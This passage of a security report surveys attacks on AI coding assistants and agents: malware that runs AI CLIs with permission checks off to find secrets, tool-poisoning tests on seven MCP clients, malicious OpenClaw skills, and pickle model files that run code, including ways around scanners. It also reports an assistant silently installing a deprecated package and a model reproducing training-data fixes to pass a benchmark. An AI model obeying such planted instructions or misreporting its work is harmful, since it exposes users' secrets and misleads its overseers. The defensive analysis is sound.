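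Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, called the attack the first known case of malware that used developers' AI tools. The malware looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the computer, started whichever it found with the permission checks switched off, and asked for a list of files likely to contain secrets. A written request can cover files that a fixed search would miss, and it is easy to change, as the attackers did twice within hours.

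The AI search did not work well. In Wiz's sample of more than a thousand cases, about half of the victims had one of the tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refusals rose when the attackers described the job as authorised "penetration testing", a professional test of a system's defences. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because it is limited to the project folder by default. Overall, the search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases, and about 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 working secrets. The malware's ordinary code did most of the damage by copying access tokens directly.

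Nx then replaced its stored publishing token, which an attacker can steal and reuse, with a method in which npm checks that a release comes from the project's own build system. A person must now approve each release with a second login factor, and outside contributors cannot trigger automatic processes without approval. These changes protect Nx's releases, but any malware already running on a computer can still start the assistants in the same way.

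### Seven clients under four attacks

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested whether seven applications that use MCP were vulnerable to tool poisoning, in which a tool's description hides instructions for the model. They published the results in March 2026 in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* Most of the applications were coding assistants, but Claude Desktop is a general chat application and Langflow is a visual tool for assembling AI programs.

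The researchers built four malicious tools and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The adding tool copied Invariant Labs' demonstration and asked for private files. Another tool claimed priority over all others so that it could record every request the user made. A fake bank-balance tool instructed the model to write a "Click here" link that sent the account number to an attacker's site. The last tool instructed the model to download and run a script before changing a setting. "Partial" in the table means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

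| Application | Read private files | Record requests | Disguised link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
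| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

No application blocked all four attacks. Cursor failed every test, and in the first it read two secret files while the user saw only a request to add numbers. Huang and colleagues rate Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure. Cline gave the clearest warnings, but it ran the remote script, the most dangerous of the four attacks. Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI had no outright failure. The script test was easier to defend against than the others, since Cursor and Cline ran the script when the testers explicitly told them to. Both rejected an address that contained "attacker.com", which a real attacker would not use.

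Much of the protection came from the model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue all refused to read the files when running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code did worse on that test with the same model, so the surrounding software mattered too. Cursor ran on its default selection of models, so the test does not show whether its weaknesses came from those models or from Cursor itself. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were protected from disguised links by accident, because their terminals could not display them. None of the seven assistants systematically checked tool descriptions before accepting them.

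### Why ordinary patching misses these tools

Companies usually decide what to patch by comparing a list of their installed software with the CVE catalogue. This works only if the list is accurate, the flaw has a catalogue entry and somebody has written a fix.

Glow Labs, a security research group, found a case where all three conditions failed. When a developer asks an assistant to connect to GitHub through MCP, the assistant must choose a package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes sessions in which the assistant chose one of Anthropic's old example servers, which the maintainers had abandoned in May 2025, although GitHub offers its own server. In 98% of these sessions, the assistant had apparently remembered the name from its training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package.

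Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an abandoned server had turned up, so the 98% describes where the name came from in those sessions, not how often assistants make this mistake. Download counts give a better idea of the scale, though one user can account for many downloads. Since July 2025, people and automated systems have downloaded the abandoned packages from npm more than 17.3 million times.

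Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser, where a prompt injection can make the agent start any program in place of the browser. The developer has approved browsing, and the assistant treats that approval as covering this as well. The maintainers said they would not fix the server because it is abandoned. The flaws have no CVEs, and the server does not appear in a project's list of components because a launcher fetches it when needed. Nobody has seen an attack that uses these flaws.

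The packages are also difficult to remove. npm lets owners delete a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and the abandoned GitHub server had 185,239. Owners can mark a package as deprecated, but it still installs. In one session the assistant looked up the package, saw the deprecation notice, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

Careful companies pin a server to one version to keep out malicious updates like the one to postmark-mcp. But a server depends on dozens of other packages, whose versions may still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reported that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found a server in the company's lab that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although the assistant always started it from the same release.

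The project had a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency and a fingerprint of its contents. The launcher ignored that file and chose versions again each time it rebuilt the server's environment, so 23 of the 69 packages changed, including the one that handles encryption. Malicious releases are often available for only a few hours, and frequent rebuilding makes a computer more likely to fetch one. The MCP servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. Corelight reviewed 35 servers from two catalogues and its own lab, and the recommended installation instructions for 23 of them had a similar weakness. The sample was not random, so the proportion may differ for MCP servers in general.

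Corelight then installed five servers strictly from their lock files. Over two weeks the assistants started them 457 times, and no dependency changed. But installing this way also stops security fixes from arriving. In one frozen server, 40 packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, so somebody has to check for flaws and update it by hand. As a compromise, StepSecurity proposes refusing any package version less than two days old. This rule would have blocked both the Nx packages and the bad Amazon Q release if a company had applied it to everything its developers' tools install. StepSecurity's check applies only to changes that developers propose to a project, so it would not check a server that an assistant launches.

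A repaired version of the coding assistant OpenCode existed, but users had no notice that they needed it. The security company Pillar Security found that a malicious remote MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows computer when OpenCode logged in to the server. OpenCode passed the login page address supplied by the server to PowerShell, Windows' command program, without marking it as plain text, so PowerShell could run part of the address as a command.

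Pillar reported the flaw at the end of August 2026. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, repaired it on 28 September without a CVE or a security notice, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Pillar rated it 9.8 out of 10 and published it on 19 October. For those three weeks, a company that relied on scanners had no way to learn that its developers should update. Anomaly said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Anthropic made a similar argument about the commands that start local servers, but the argument is less convincing for a remote server, because someone who connects to one agrees to send it requests and has no reason to expect it to run programs on their computer.

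### Is the code itself secure?

An assistant can also introduce a vulnerability without any attacker's involvement, by writing flawed code that someone later finds and exploits. Developers quickly notice when a program fails to do what they asked, but they may not notice that it also acts on malicious input, because normal use doesn't include such input.

In June, Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, measured how often an AI coding assistant's code worked and how often it was secure. Endor Labs, the security company where Compagna works, gave Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The model passed the functional tests on 59.8% of tasks and the security tests, which checked whether its code closed the vulnerability, on 19.0%. If every secure solution also worked, about one working solution in three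 was secure.

One of the successes involved Streamlit, a tool for building web applications. Its error messages repeated the address a visitor had requested, so an attacker could put a script in a link that would run in the victim's browser. Fable 5 fixed this by removing the address from the messages. No earlier model in the benchmark had solved that task.

Compagna also confirmed cheating on 38 of the benchmark's tasks, and in 33 of them the model had reproduced the published repair from its training data. The model's 34-line repair for the numerical library NumPy matched the original exactly, including the comments. The reported percentages evidently leave out some tasks, since no whole number out of 200 gives 59.8%. Another 15 attempts ran past the 40-minute limit, which lowered the score for reasons unrelated to security.

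Every task came from code in which human programmers had let a vulnerability into a public project, so the result does not show that four-fifths of all AI-written code is insecure. Most code offers fewer chances for such mistakes. The test also covers one model in one assistant, and Endor Labs sells tools for finding insecure code. Still, the gap between the two scores is large, and a developer who accepts code because it works will miss the security flaws.

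### Which problems better models would solve

Better models would help most with insecure code and planted instructions, since the choice of model mattered far more than the framework in Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning tests. Even without the syntax error, the attempt to wipe computers through Amazon Q would have failed if the model had refused. But that attacker controlled a release and could have replaced the English instruction with an ordinary command, so the remedy that mattered was a token with fewer permissions.

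A better model would only partly solve the problem of abandoned packages. Its knowledge stops when training ends, and some of the packages it remembers will be abandoned later. It could still check packages before installing them and tell the user what it found. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow thinks model makers are unlikely to retrain a model for this, and suggests that the assistant's own software refuse deprecated packages. Every assistant maker would have to add that rule, but it would work with any model. No improvement in the model would have fixed the shifting dependencies or OpenCode's login, because the launcher and PowerShell caused those problems without involving the model.

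Progress in general ability may not be enough even for writing secure code. Fable 5 had strong results in software engineering and in attacking software when it was released. It solved four of Compagna's tasks that no earlier model had solved, but its overall scores on the benchmark were only average.

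## OpenClaw and its add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that works as a personal assistant on its owner's computer. Like a coding assistant, it can read files, run commands and install new tools, but its makers intend it for everyday life as well as programming. The owner messages it through an app such as WhatsApp, and it can carry out scheduled tasks while the owner is away. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 and renamed it Clawdbot at the start of January 2026. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, he changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later.

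### What Clawdbot could do

On the Clawdbot project page in January 2026, Steinberger described the agent as an assistant for a single user. It could control a web browser, use the cameras of connected devices and record their screens. It could also search for new skills, the project's name for add-ons, and install them by itself. Installation took two commands. The first downloaded the program from npm, and the second opened a setup wizard and installed the gateway, a background program that receives messages, passes them to a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses.

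Two protections were on by default. The gateway accepted connections only from programs on the same computer. If a stranger messaged the assistant, it replied with a code and ignored the message until the owner approved that code.

Users had to set up the other protections themselves. According to OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), the project's guide as of 25 January, the gateway required a login only if the user had set a password or token. The wizard had started creating tokens for users, but those who skipped it had none, and any program on the computer could then change the gateway's settings. The sandbox was also optional. Without it, commands ran directly on the computer, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026). This was the default for the owner's conversations, to give the agent "full access when it's just you", according to the project page.

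The developers acknowledged that prompt injection "is not solved" and can happen even if only the owner can message the assistant. The earliest version of the guide, OpenClaw's *Security* (2025), dates from 3 December 2025, nine days after the release. It describes an episode from the first day, when a friendly tester asked the assistant to list the files in the home folder and the assistant posted the whole list in a group chat.

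### Installations open to the internet

The project became popular in late January. By the 29th it had collected more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). A day later Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded 117,532 stars, and by mid-February there were 200,000. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest rather than how many people ran the program.

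Internet scans give a better idea of use, but only for installations that outsiders can reach. A scanner contacts many internet addresses and counts those where the program responds. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 OpenClaw installations at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries, according to HackerNoobTips (one address can host several installations). SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations as vulnerable, which would be about 25,000, but only 12,812 as open to an attacker running commands on them.

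By April the number was far higher. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026), on an OpenClaw fan site, cites research by the security company Cyera and reports about 245,000 publicly accessible servers. Growth probably explains some of the difference, and the companies may also have identified and counted installations differently. Both numbers measure exposure, not break-ins, and a reachable gateway may still require a login. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* gives another figure from the early months, 1,862 servers without authentication, but it counts MCP servers, not OpenClaw installations.

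An ordinary OpenClaw installation accepts only local connections by default, according to the January guide. The project's container images, ready-made packages that people often use on rented servers, accept outside connections by default, according to the official documentation. HackerNoobTips blames a default setting that made OpenClaw accept connections from the whole internet, which is wrong for ordinary installations.

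A reverse proxy, a program that forwards requests from the internet, can also expose a local gateway. The forwarded requests seem to come from the gateway's own computer. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), one of OpenClaw's messaging connections trusted every request that looked local, so strangers could get past its password.

### The first serious flaws

Even users who kept the gateway local were at risk from a flaw that became public around the start of February. OpenClaw's control page runs in the owner's browser and stores the gateway's token. The page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it and connected at once, without checking the address. If the owner opened a link containing the address of an attacker's server, the page would send the token there.

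With the token, the attacker could switch off safety controls and run commands on the owner's computer, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. Accepting only local connections did not prevent the attack, because it went through the victim's own browser, which could connect locally, according to the project's own advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026).

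The flaw had a severity of 8.8, and the maintainers fixed it in a version released on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). Sources disagree about whether the flaw became public before the fix. Hive Pro's *One Click to Compromise* dates the first disclosure to 26 January, but the University of Toronto gives 3 February, and the official catalogue entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), appeared on 1 February. The 26 January date may refer to a private report. An assessment added on 3 February to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) records a demonstration of the attack but no known use of it.

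The patch came roughly two months after the product's release. Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers, but OpenClaw runs on its users' machines, so they were protected only after installing the new version.

More flaws soon followed. The gateway let a program skip the identity check by supplying any token, even an incorrect one. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 9.8 and lists version 2026.2.2 as the first with the fix. In April Cyera disclosed four more flaws, which have since been patched. The worst, with a severity of 9.6, let an attacker write files outside a sandbox by changing the destination after the program checked it but before it wrote the file. The sandbox is optional, so many of the 245,000 reachable servers were probably not open to this attack, although servers without a sandbox have less protection to begin with.

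Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that few people were checking OpenClaw's code in mid-February. Fort's company had used an autonomous AI system to find and help fix 15 flaws in about two weeks. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 a day. The maintainers had published 535 of them as real and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports that senders had marked critical, 95 were invalid.

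The maintainers made these judgments themselves, using a written list of what the program is supposed to allow. Steinberger mocked reports that amounted to "plugins execute code". Such reports describe a real danger, but the maintainers consider that behavior part of the product, so the number of published flaws understates how many ways an owner can be harmed.

### Malicious skills

Anyone could upload a skill to ClawHub, the project's marketplace, and criminals did so within about two months of the first release. In January Koi Security, the company that had exposed the postmark-mcp package, audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, according to gentic.news. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc and credited an OpenClaw bot with the find. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) lists this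 report among several from early 2026, including one by the security company Trend Micro on skills that distributed Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs.

The malicious skills often had professional documentation and harmless-looking names, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). Some attacks targeted users instead of the model. A fake Google skill, for example, tricked people into installing malware themselves.

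Later counts differ widely:

| Who counted | Skills examined | Flagged by a scan | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | Not given | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 534 with critical issues (13.4%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| SpiderRating | 10,198 | 552 (5.4%) | 42 (0.4%) |
| Antiy | Not given | Not given | 1,184 |

Much of the difference comes from what each company counted. These scanners use fixed rules and language-model judges to look for suspicious features, such as encoded instructions that a person can't read. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes one with eight detection policies. A skill can trip a rule because it was written carelessly, so Snyk, a security company, had people review its results, and only about one in seven of the skills with critical issues were malicious. SpiderRating confirmed about one in thirteen in *State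 of MCP Security 2026*.

Summaries often fail to distinguish malicious skills from flawed ones. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* gives Snyk's total as 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that number matches the 36% of skills that had any flaw.

The ClawHavoc campaign also distorts the comparison. One attacker who uploads hundreds of near-copies can raise the share of malicious skills from almost nothing to a tenth, and a scan done after the marketplace removed them would find few. Antiy's larger number, which Obot cites, refers to the same campaign, so either the campaign had grown or Antiy counted more loosely. These are all counts of skills, and the number of people who installed them could be much larger or smaller.

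### Harm without malicious code

A skill consists of a file called SKILL.md, which explains a task to the agent in plain language, and often a script that does part of the work. The agent reads the descriptions of its skills, chooses one that suits the request and follows it (*VeriGrey*, 2026). The second most downloaded skill on ClawHub let the agent find and add more skills, so an owner might never have seen some of the instructions the agent follows.

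A skill for sorting invoices could include a step that tells the agent to first send a copy of the folder to a backup service. The agent can already read the folder and use the network, so it needs no new permission. A virus scanner would find no harmful program because there is none. Only the address reveals the theft, since a legitimate backup skill could contain the same instruction with a different address.

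This makes skills harder to check than tool descriptions. A scanner can treat an order to the model as suspicious in a tool description, but a skill is made of orders. Noma Security makes a related point about monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). A company can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back, but a skill's text becomes part of the model's input. Its effect there depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list in advance what it will do. Some skills also tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, and the owner of that address can change those instructions after a reviewer has approved the skill.

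The largest study of such components is by OX Security, the company that disputed MCP's design with Anthropic. Between July and October 2026, it examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI (the main public library of Python code), MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 26% of the skills OX flagged used prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code when someone installed or loaded them. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% used prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation or loading. Instructions in 44% of the flagged skills directed the agent to send data out. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, OX's research lead, said attackers "just have to convince" the agent to use the permissions it already has.

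These percentages describe only the skills that OX had flagged, so they don't show how common harmful skills are. An instruction to send data out can also be legitimate, since a skill that updates an online calendar has to send data to it. The zero partly reflects the format, because installing an npm package can start a script automatically, while installing a skill mostly means copying a folder. A script in that folder can still do harm when the agent runs it later, and the Mac malware shows that attackers still used ordinary malicious code.

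OX found that 82% of MCP servers, evidently counting only the flagged ones, were malicious in the first version it observed. Staying on an old version, a standard defence that would have protected users of postmark-mcp, does not help against a component that was harmful from the start.

### Warnings and bans

Security companies began warning about OpenClaw within days after it became popular, and Cisco found a third-party skill that sent out data without the user's knowledge. One of the project's own maintainers wrote on Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line. According to Penligent, Microsoft advised companies to treat it as untrusted code and try it only on isolated machines with separate accounts. In March, Chinese authorities moved to restrict its use at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

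OpenClaw kept spreading despite the warnings. Several Chinese local governments announced plans to build an industry around it, and by May Microsoft was testing a desktop product based on it. By July ClawHub had more than 56,000 skills, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), about twenty times as many as Koi had audited in January. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still described OpenClaw as very useful but a major security challenge.

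### What the maintainers changed

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation took over the project. The maintainers tightened several defaults in the following months. Plugins are add-ons whose code runs inside the gateway. From a test version of 31 March, about two months after Koi's audit, OpenClaw stopped installing a plugin if its scan found dangerous code or failed to run. The same rule applied to the extra software that some skills need. Users could override these blocks with an explicit command, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

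| Protection | January 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections to the gateway | Refused | Refused, except in container images |
| Gateway login | Only if the user or the wizard set one | Required |
| Messages from strangers | Ignored until the owner approves a code | Ignored until the owner approves a code, in most chat apps |
| Plugins with dangerous code | Left to the user's judgment | Blocked unless the user overrides |
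| Passwords and keys | In files on the user's disk | Optional secret store, not encrypted |
| Sandbox | Off | Off |

The information about the later defaults comes from OpenClaw's *Security*, the official documentation as of October. The information about the login comes from an unofficial guide, OpenClaw Academy's *How to Secure Your OpenClaw Agent*.

ClawHub now checks uploads with its own scanner, human moderators and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and OpenClaw refuses to install a release that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined. But in one month in spring, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. Trail of Bits, a security company, also got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector and several others.

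The developers also improved the approval request OpenClaw shows before running a command. The check had looked only at the outer command, so a deletion wrapped inside another command could pass. It now also examines the commands inside common wrappers. According to the maintainers' post on the OpenClaw blog, the harder problem is that people who see too many requests switch them off within minutes. At the time of the post, a system that judges whether a command fits the owner's current task was still experimental.

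The maintainers published 106 releases in 230 days before releasing version 2.0 on 30 August. According to the OpenClaw blog, they simplified installation in that version and moved most of the configuration out of the initial setup. They left the sandbox off, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a critical article in The Register. This made the program easier for inexperienced people to install, but they still had to know about its strongest protection and turn it on.

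The code itself seems to be in better condition. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported in September that Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The maintainers had by then repaired all those that needed action. Several flaws arose when a permission did not carry over correctly between steps of an agent's task, or when an agent kept working after its owner had withdrawn access.

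Whether the sandbox should be on by default depends on whom the product is for. Steinberger argues that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that companies and groups should use separate agents and turn the sandbox on. In February, *Agents of Chaos* reported serious failures after twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objected that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and left out the sandbox, then presented this setup as what users get.

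The objection is fair about the administrator rights and the guardrails, but weaker about the sandbox and the broad access to commands, because the default settings produce both conditions. Trusting the owner is also not enough, since the agent reads web pages, emails and skills that other people wrote.

The best argument for the default is that an assistant is much less useful if it can't access its owner's files and programs. NanoClaw, a smaller agent that can use the same skills, instead runs in a container by default, and its users must install the connection to ClawHub themselves.

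## Model files that can run code

A harmful OpenClaw skill is hard to recognise because every skill gives an agent instructions, but an AI model file doesn't need to contain any. A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which its makers save to a file for others to download. Many people get these files from Hugging Face, a website that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). For years, the usual file format could also hold a program, which ran on the computer of anyone who opened the file. Unlike prompt injection, this weakness can be fixed, by using a format that can hold only numbers. Hugging Face built one and made it the default on its site.

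### How opening a file runs a program

Most AI developers work in the programming language Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects from a running program. PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building models, saves them with pickle by default.

A pickle file is a series of small instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and Python carries them out in order. Most are harmless, such as starting a list or adding a number to it, but Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) explains that two are dangerous. One fetches a function by name from anywhere in Python, and the other runs that function with inputs taken from the file. Legitimate model files use them to rebuild the model's parts. An attacker can use them to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands and give it a command, which runs while the file is loading. The model can then work normally,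 so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

Python's developers had warned about pickle long before anyone used it to share AI models. In March 2008, almost nine years before PyTorch's public release in January 2017, *An official complaint regarding the marshal and pickle documentation* (Broytmann, 2008) quoted a warning already in Python's documentation: "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source." The warning did not explain what could go wrong until 2019, when the change *Warn more strongly and clearly about pickle security* (Python, 2019) added that a malicious file can run arbitrary code.

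In March 2021 Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on machine-learning files. It released Fickling, a tool that can inspect a pickle file or insert code into one, and used it to alter a PyTorch model. Anyone who loaded the altered model would unknowingly send the files in the current folder to a remote server. Trail of Bits had told PyTorch's maintainers about the danger in January. The maintainers replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users had to judge for themselves whether to trust a model. That is a fair answer for a file from a colleague but a poor one for strangers' models on a public website. Trail of Bits also pointed out that many users had no background in computer science, let alone security.

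### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released a replacement format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the shape, position and other details of each block of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. To load the model, a program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for fetching or running a function, so an attacker cannot include one in the file. The loading program treats everything in the file as data, much as a parameterised query prevents SQL injection by treating user input as data.

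A bug in the loading program could still give an attacker a way in, so Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI paid for an outside audit. Two Trail of Bits consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. In the *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), they reported no high-severity flaws and three of medium severity. One was that the software accepted a file with extra data after the last number. An attacker could use this to make one file valid in two formats, so that two programs would read it as two different models. The developers fixed this. In its announcement, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, EleutherAI stressed that the auditors had found no way to run code, but acknowledged that nobody can prove a program has no flaws.

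The auditors did find such a risk in the tool that converts old PyTorch files to safetensors, because it has to open the pickle file first. The security company HiddenLayer later exploited the same kind of weakness in Hugging Face's conversion bot, which proposes converted files to model owners. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a malicious PyTorch model let the researchers impersonate the bot, and an attacker could have done the same to replace other people's models.

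Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to load models, already loaded safetensors files in preference to other formats if the safetensors software was installed. After the audit, the company began installing that software with Transformers and planned to make safetensors the standard format for saving models within a few months. By April 2026 it was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's site, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

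### Malicious uploads and the scanners that look for them

Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users' machines* (2024) reports that in February 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious functions, some of which gave an attacker lasting access to the victim's computer. JFrog had excluded false alarms from the count, but *Some Models Pose Security Risk* cautions that many of the models may have been security researchers' own tests. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two models that connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever controlled that address a command line on the victim's machine. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, reports that Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours. The case also showed that a damaged pickle file can do harm, because Python runs the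 instructions at the start of the file before it reaches the damaged part.

Hugging Face checks pickle files with several scanners, including PickleScan, which it developed with Microsoft. A scanner lists the functions a file would fetch and compares them with lists of dangerous or safe ones. Scanning is far weaker than removing the instructions. For existing PyTorch files, according to the safetensors announcement, "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files".

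The name of a function often doesn't reveal what a file will do with it. Files for models in the YOLO family, which recognise objects in images, use a general-purpose Python function to rebuild the model, and attackers can use the same function. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on 706 harmless models, most of which had no scan result on Hugging Face. PickleScan wrongly flagged 25% of the models it could read and Fickling 99.6%. ModelScan flagged only 4%, but failed to read almost a third of the files.

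Hugging Face's own labels had the same problem. Among 8,859 pickle files with a scan result in popular new repositories, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Users who see warnings on a third of files are likely to start ignoring them.

Scanners also miss real attacks, and researchers have published several ways to evade them. Some package the pickle data so that PyTorch can find it but the scanner can't. None of the three scanners could read any of the seven such examples in the test. Others use a dangerous function missing from the scanner's list. Still others reach a listed function indirectly, so its name never appears. ModelScan read two files that used this indirect method and flagged neither.

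DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, uses PyTorch to find the pickle data, simulates loading it without running anything dangerous, and has a language model judge the suspicious steps. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, though the benchmark contains only known attacks. An attacker might also try prompt injection on the scanner, since its language model reads material from the attacker's file.

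### PyTorch changes its default

From late 2022, PyTorch had its own safer option, a loading mode called "weights only" that users had to turn on. It still reads pickle files, but it refuses to fetch any function outside a short list needed to rebuild ordinary blocks of numbers. This works better than scanning for a list of dangerous functions, because the loader blocks unfamiliar functions by default while the scanner lets them through.

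PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that the mode would be on by default, and made the change in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) released on 29 January. *BC-Breaking Change* (mikaylagawarecki), the maintainer's explanation, cited an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who had attacked the company's model training partly by hiding code in saved models. The security lag was eight years from PyTorch's public release and four years from the Trail of Bits demonstration.

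In April 2025 the public learned that the researcher Ji'an Zhou had found a flaw in PyTorch's safe mode. In every version up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even with "weights only" switched on (GitHub Advisory Database, *PyTorch*, 2025). Users who had followed PyTorch's advice for two years had been exposed along with everybody else. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, so people who had upgraded in January were already protected.

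The flaw also undid a repair in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. vLLM had fixed a similar weakness by turning on the safe mode, but its standard installation came with PyTorch 2.5.1, so it remained open to the attack, according to Averlon's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass*. PyTorch now claims less for the safe mode, and its *Serialization semantics* documentation warns that a malicious file might still crash the program or corrupt its memory.

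### How much pickle is left

As with web encryption, the answer depends on the unit counted. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted files, while Kellas, Li and colleagues (*PickleBall*, 2025) and Qin and colleagues counted repositories.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* (October 2024) | 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories | 59% in unsafe formats, including pickle |
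| Kellas and colleagues (data from March 2025) | 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% contained pickle files |
| Qin and colleagues (data to June 2026) | 10,023 repositories less than a year old with more than 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% contained pickle files |

The last two figures suggest that people who publish a new model now rarely choose pickle. They do not show that pickle's share fell by four-fifths in 15 months, because Kellas and colleagues included old models that are still popular. The studies also identified pickle files differently, but that probably matters less. Kellas and colleagues went by the file extension, while Qin and colleagues checked the contents and found that only 580 of their 10,125 suspected files did not hold pickle data.

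In March 2025, repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion monthly downloads, including those by automated systems. About 1.7 billion came from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, which the user's software may have chosen instead. More than 400 million came from repositories that offered only pickle files, so their users had no alternative.

PyTorch's safe mode protects most of that group. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had a model that needed a function outside the approved list. Loading one of these models in safe mode produces an error. According to the error message, turning safe mode off will probably work but may let the file run any code. Some libraries turn safe mode off themselves, so their users don't see the message. One is flair, a text-analysis library with a model that had more than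 a million downloads.

### Why the replacement spread, and who still needs pickle

Few organisations had to act, because Hugging Face ran the main website for sharing models and one of the main libraries for loading them, and PyTorch's maintainers controlled the loading function that most other libraries relied on. Tool poisoning in MCP is harder to stop, partly because the developers of many separate applications would each have to add a check.

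Users also gave up very little, because most of them want only a model's weights, and the program that runs the model already specifies how to arrange them. Safetensors' developers also reported that it loaded models around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. When the R version of PyTorch adopted the format in June 2023, Falbel (2023), in *safetensors 0.1.0*, gave speed and the ability to train a model in R and use it in Python as the reasons, and did not present it as a security measure. Conversion was easy, since the bot did the work and the owner only had to accept the result.

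The pickle format remains available, much as MCP kept open registration as a fallback. Owners often leave the pickle file beside the safetensors version so that older software keeps working, and an attacker can upload a model only in pickle. PyTorch still writes pickle files by default, although Hugging Face said in April 2026 that it was working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors inside PyTorch.

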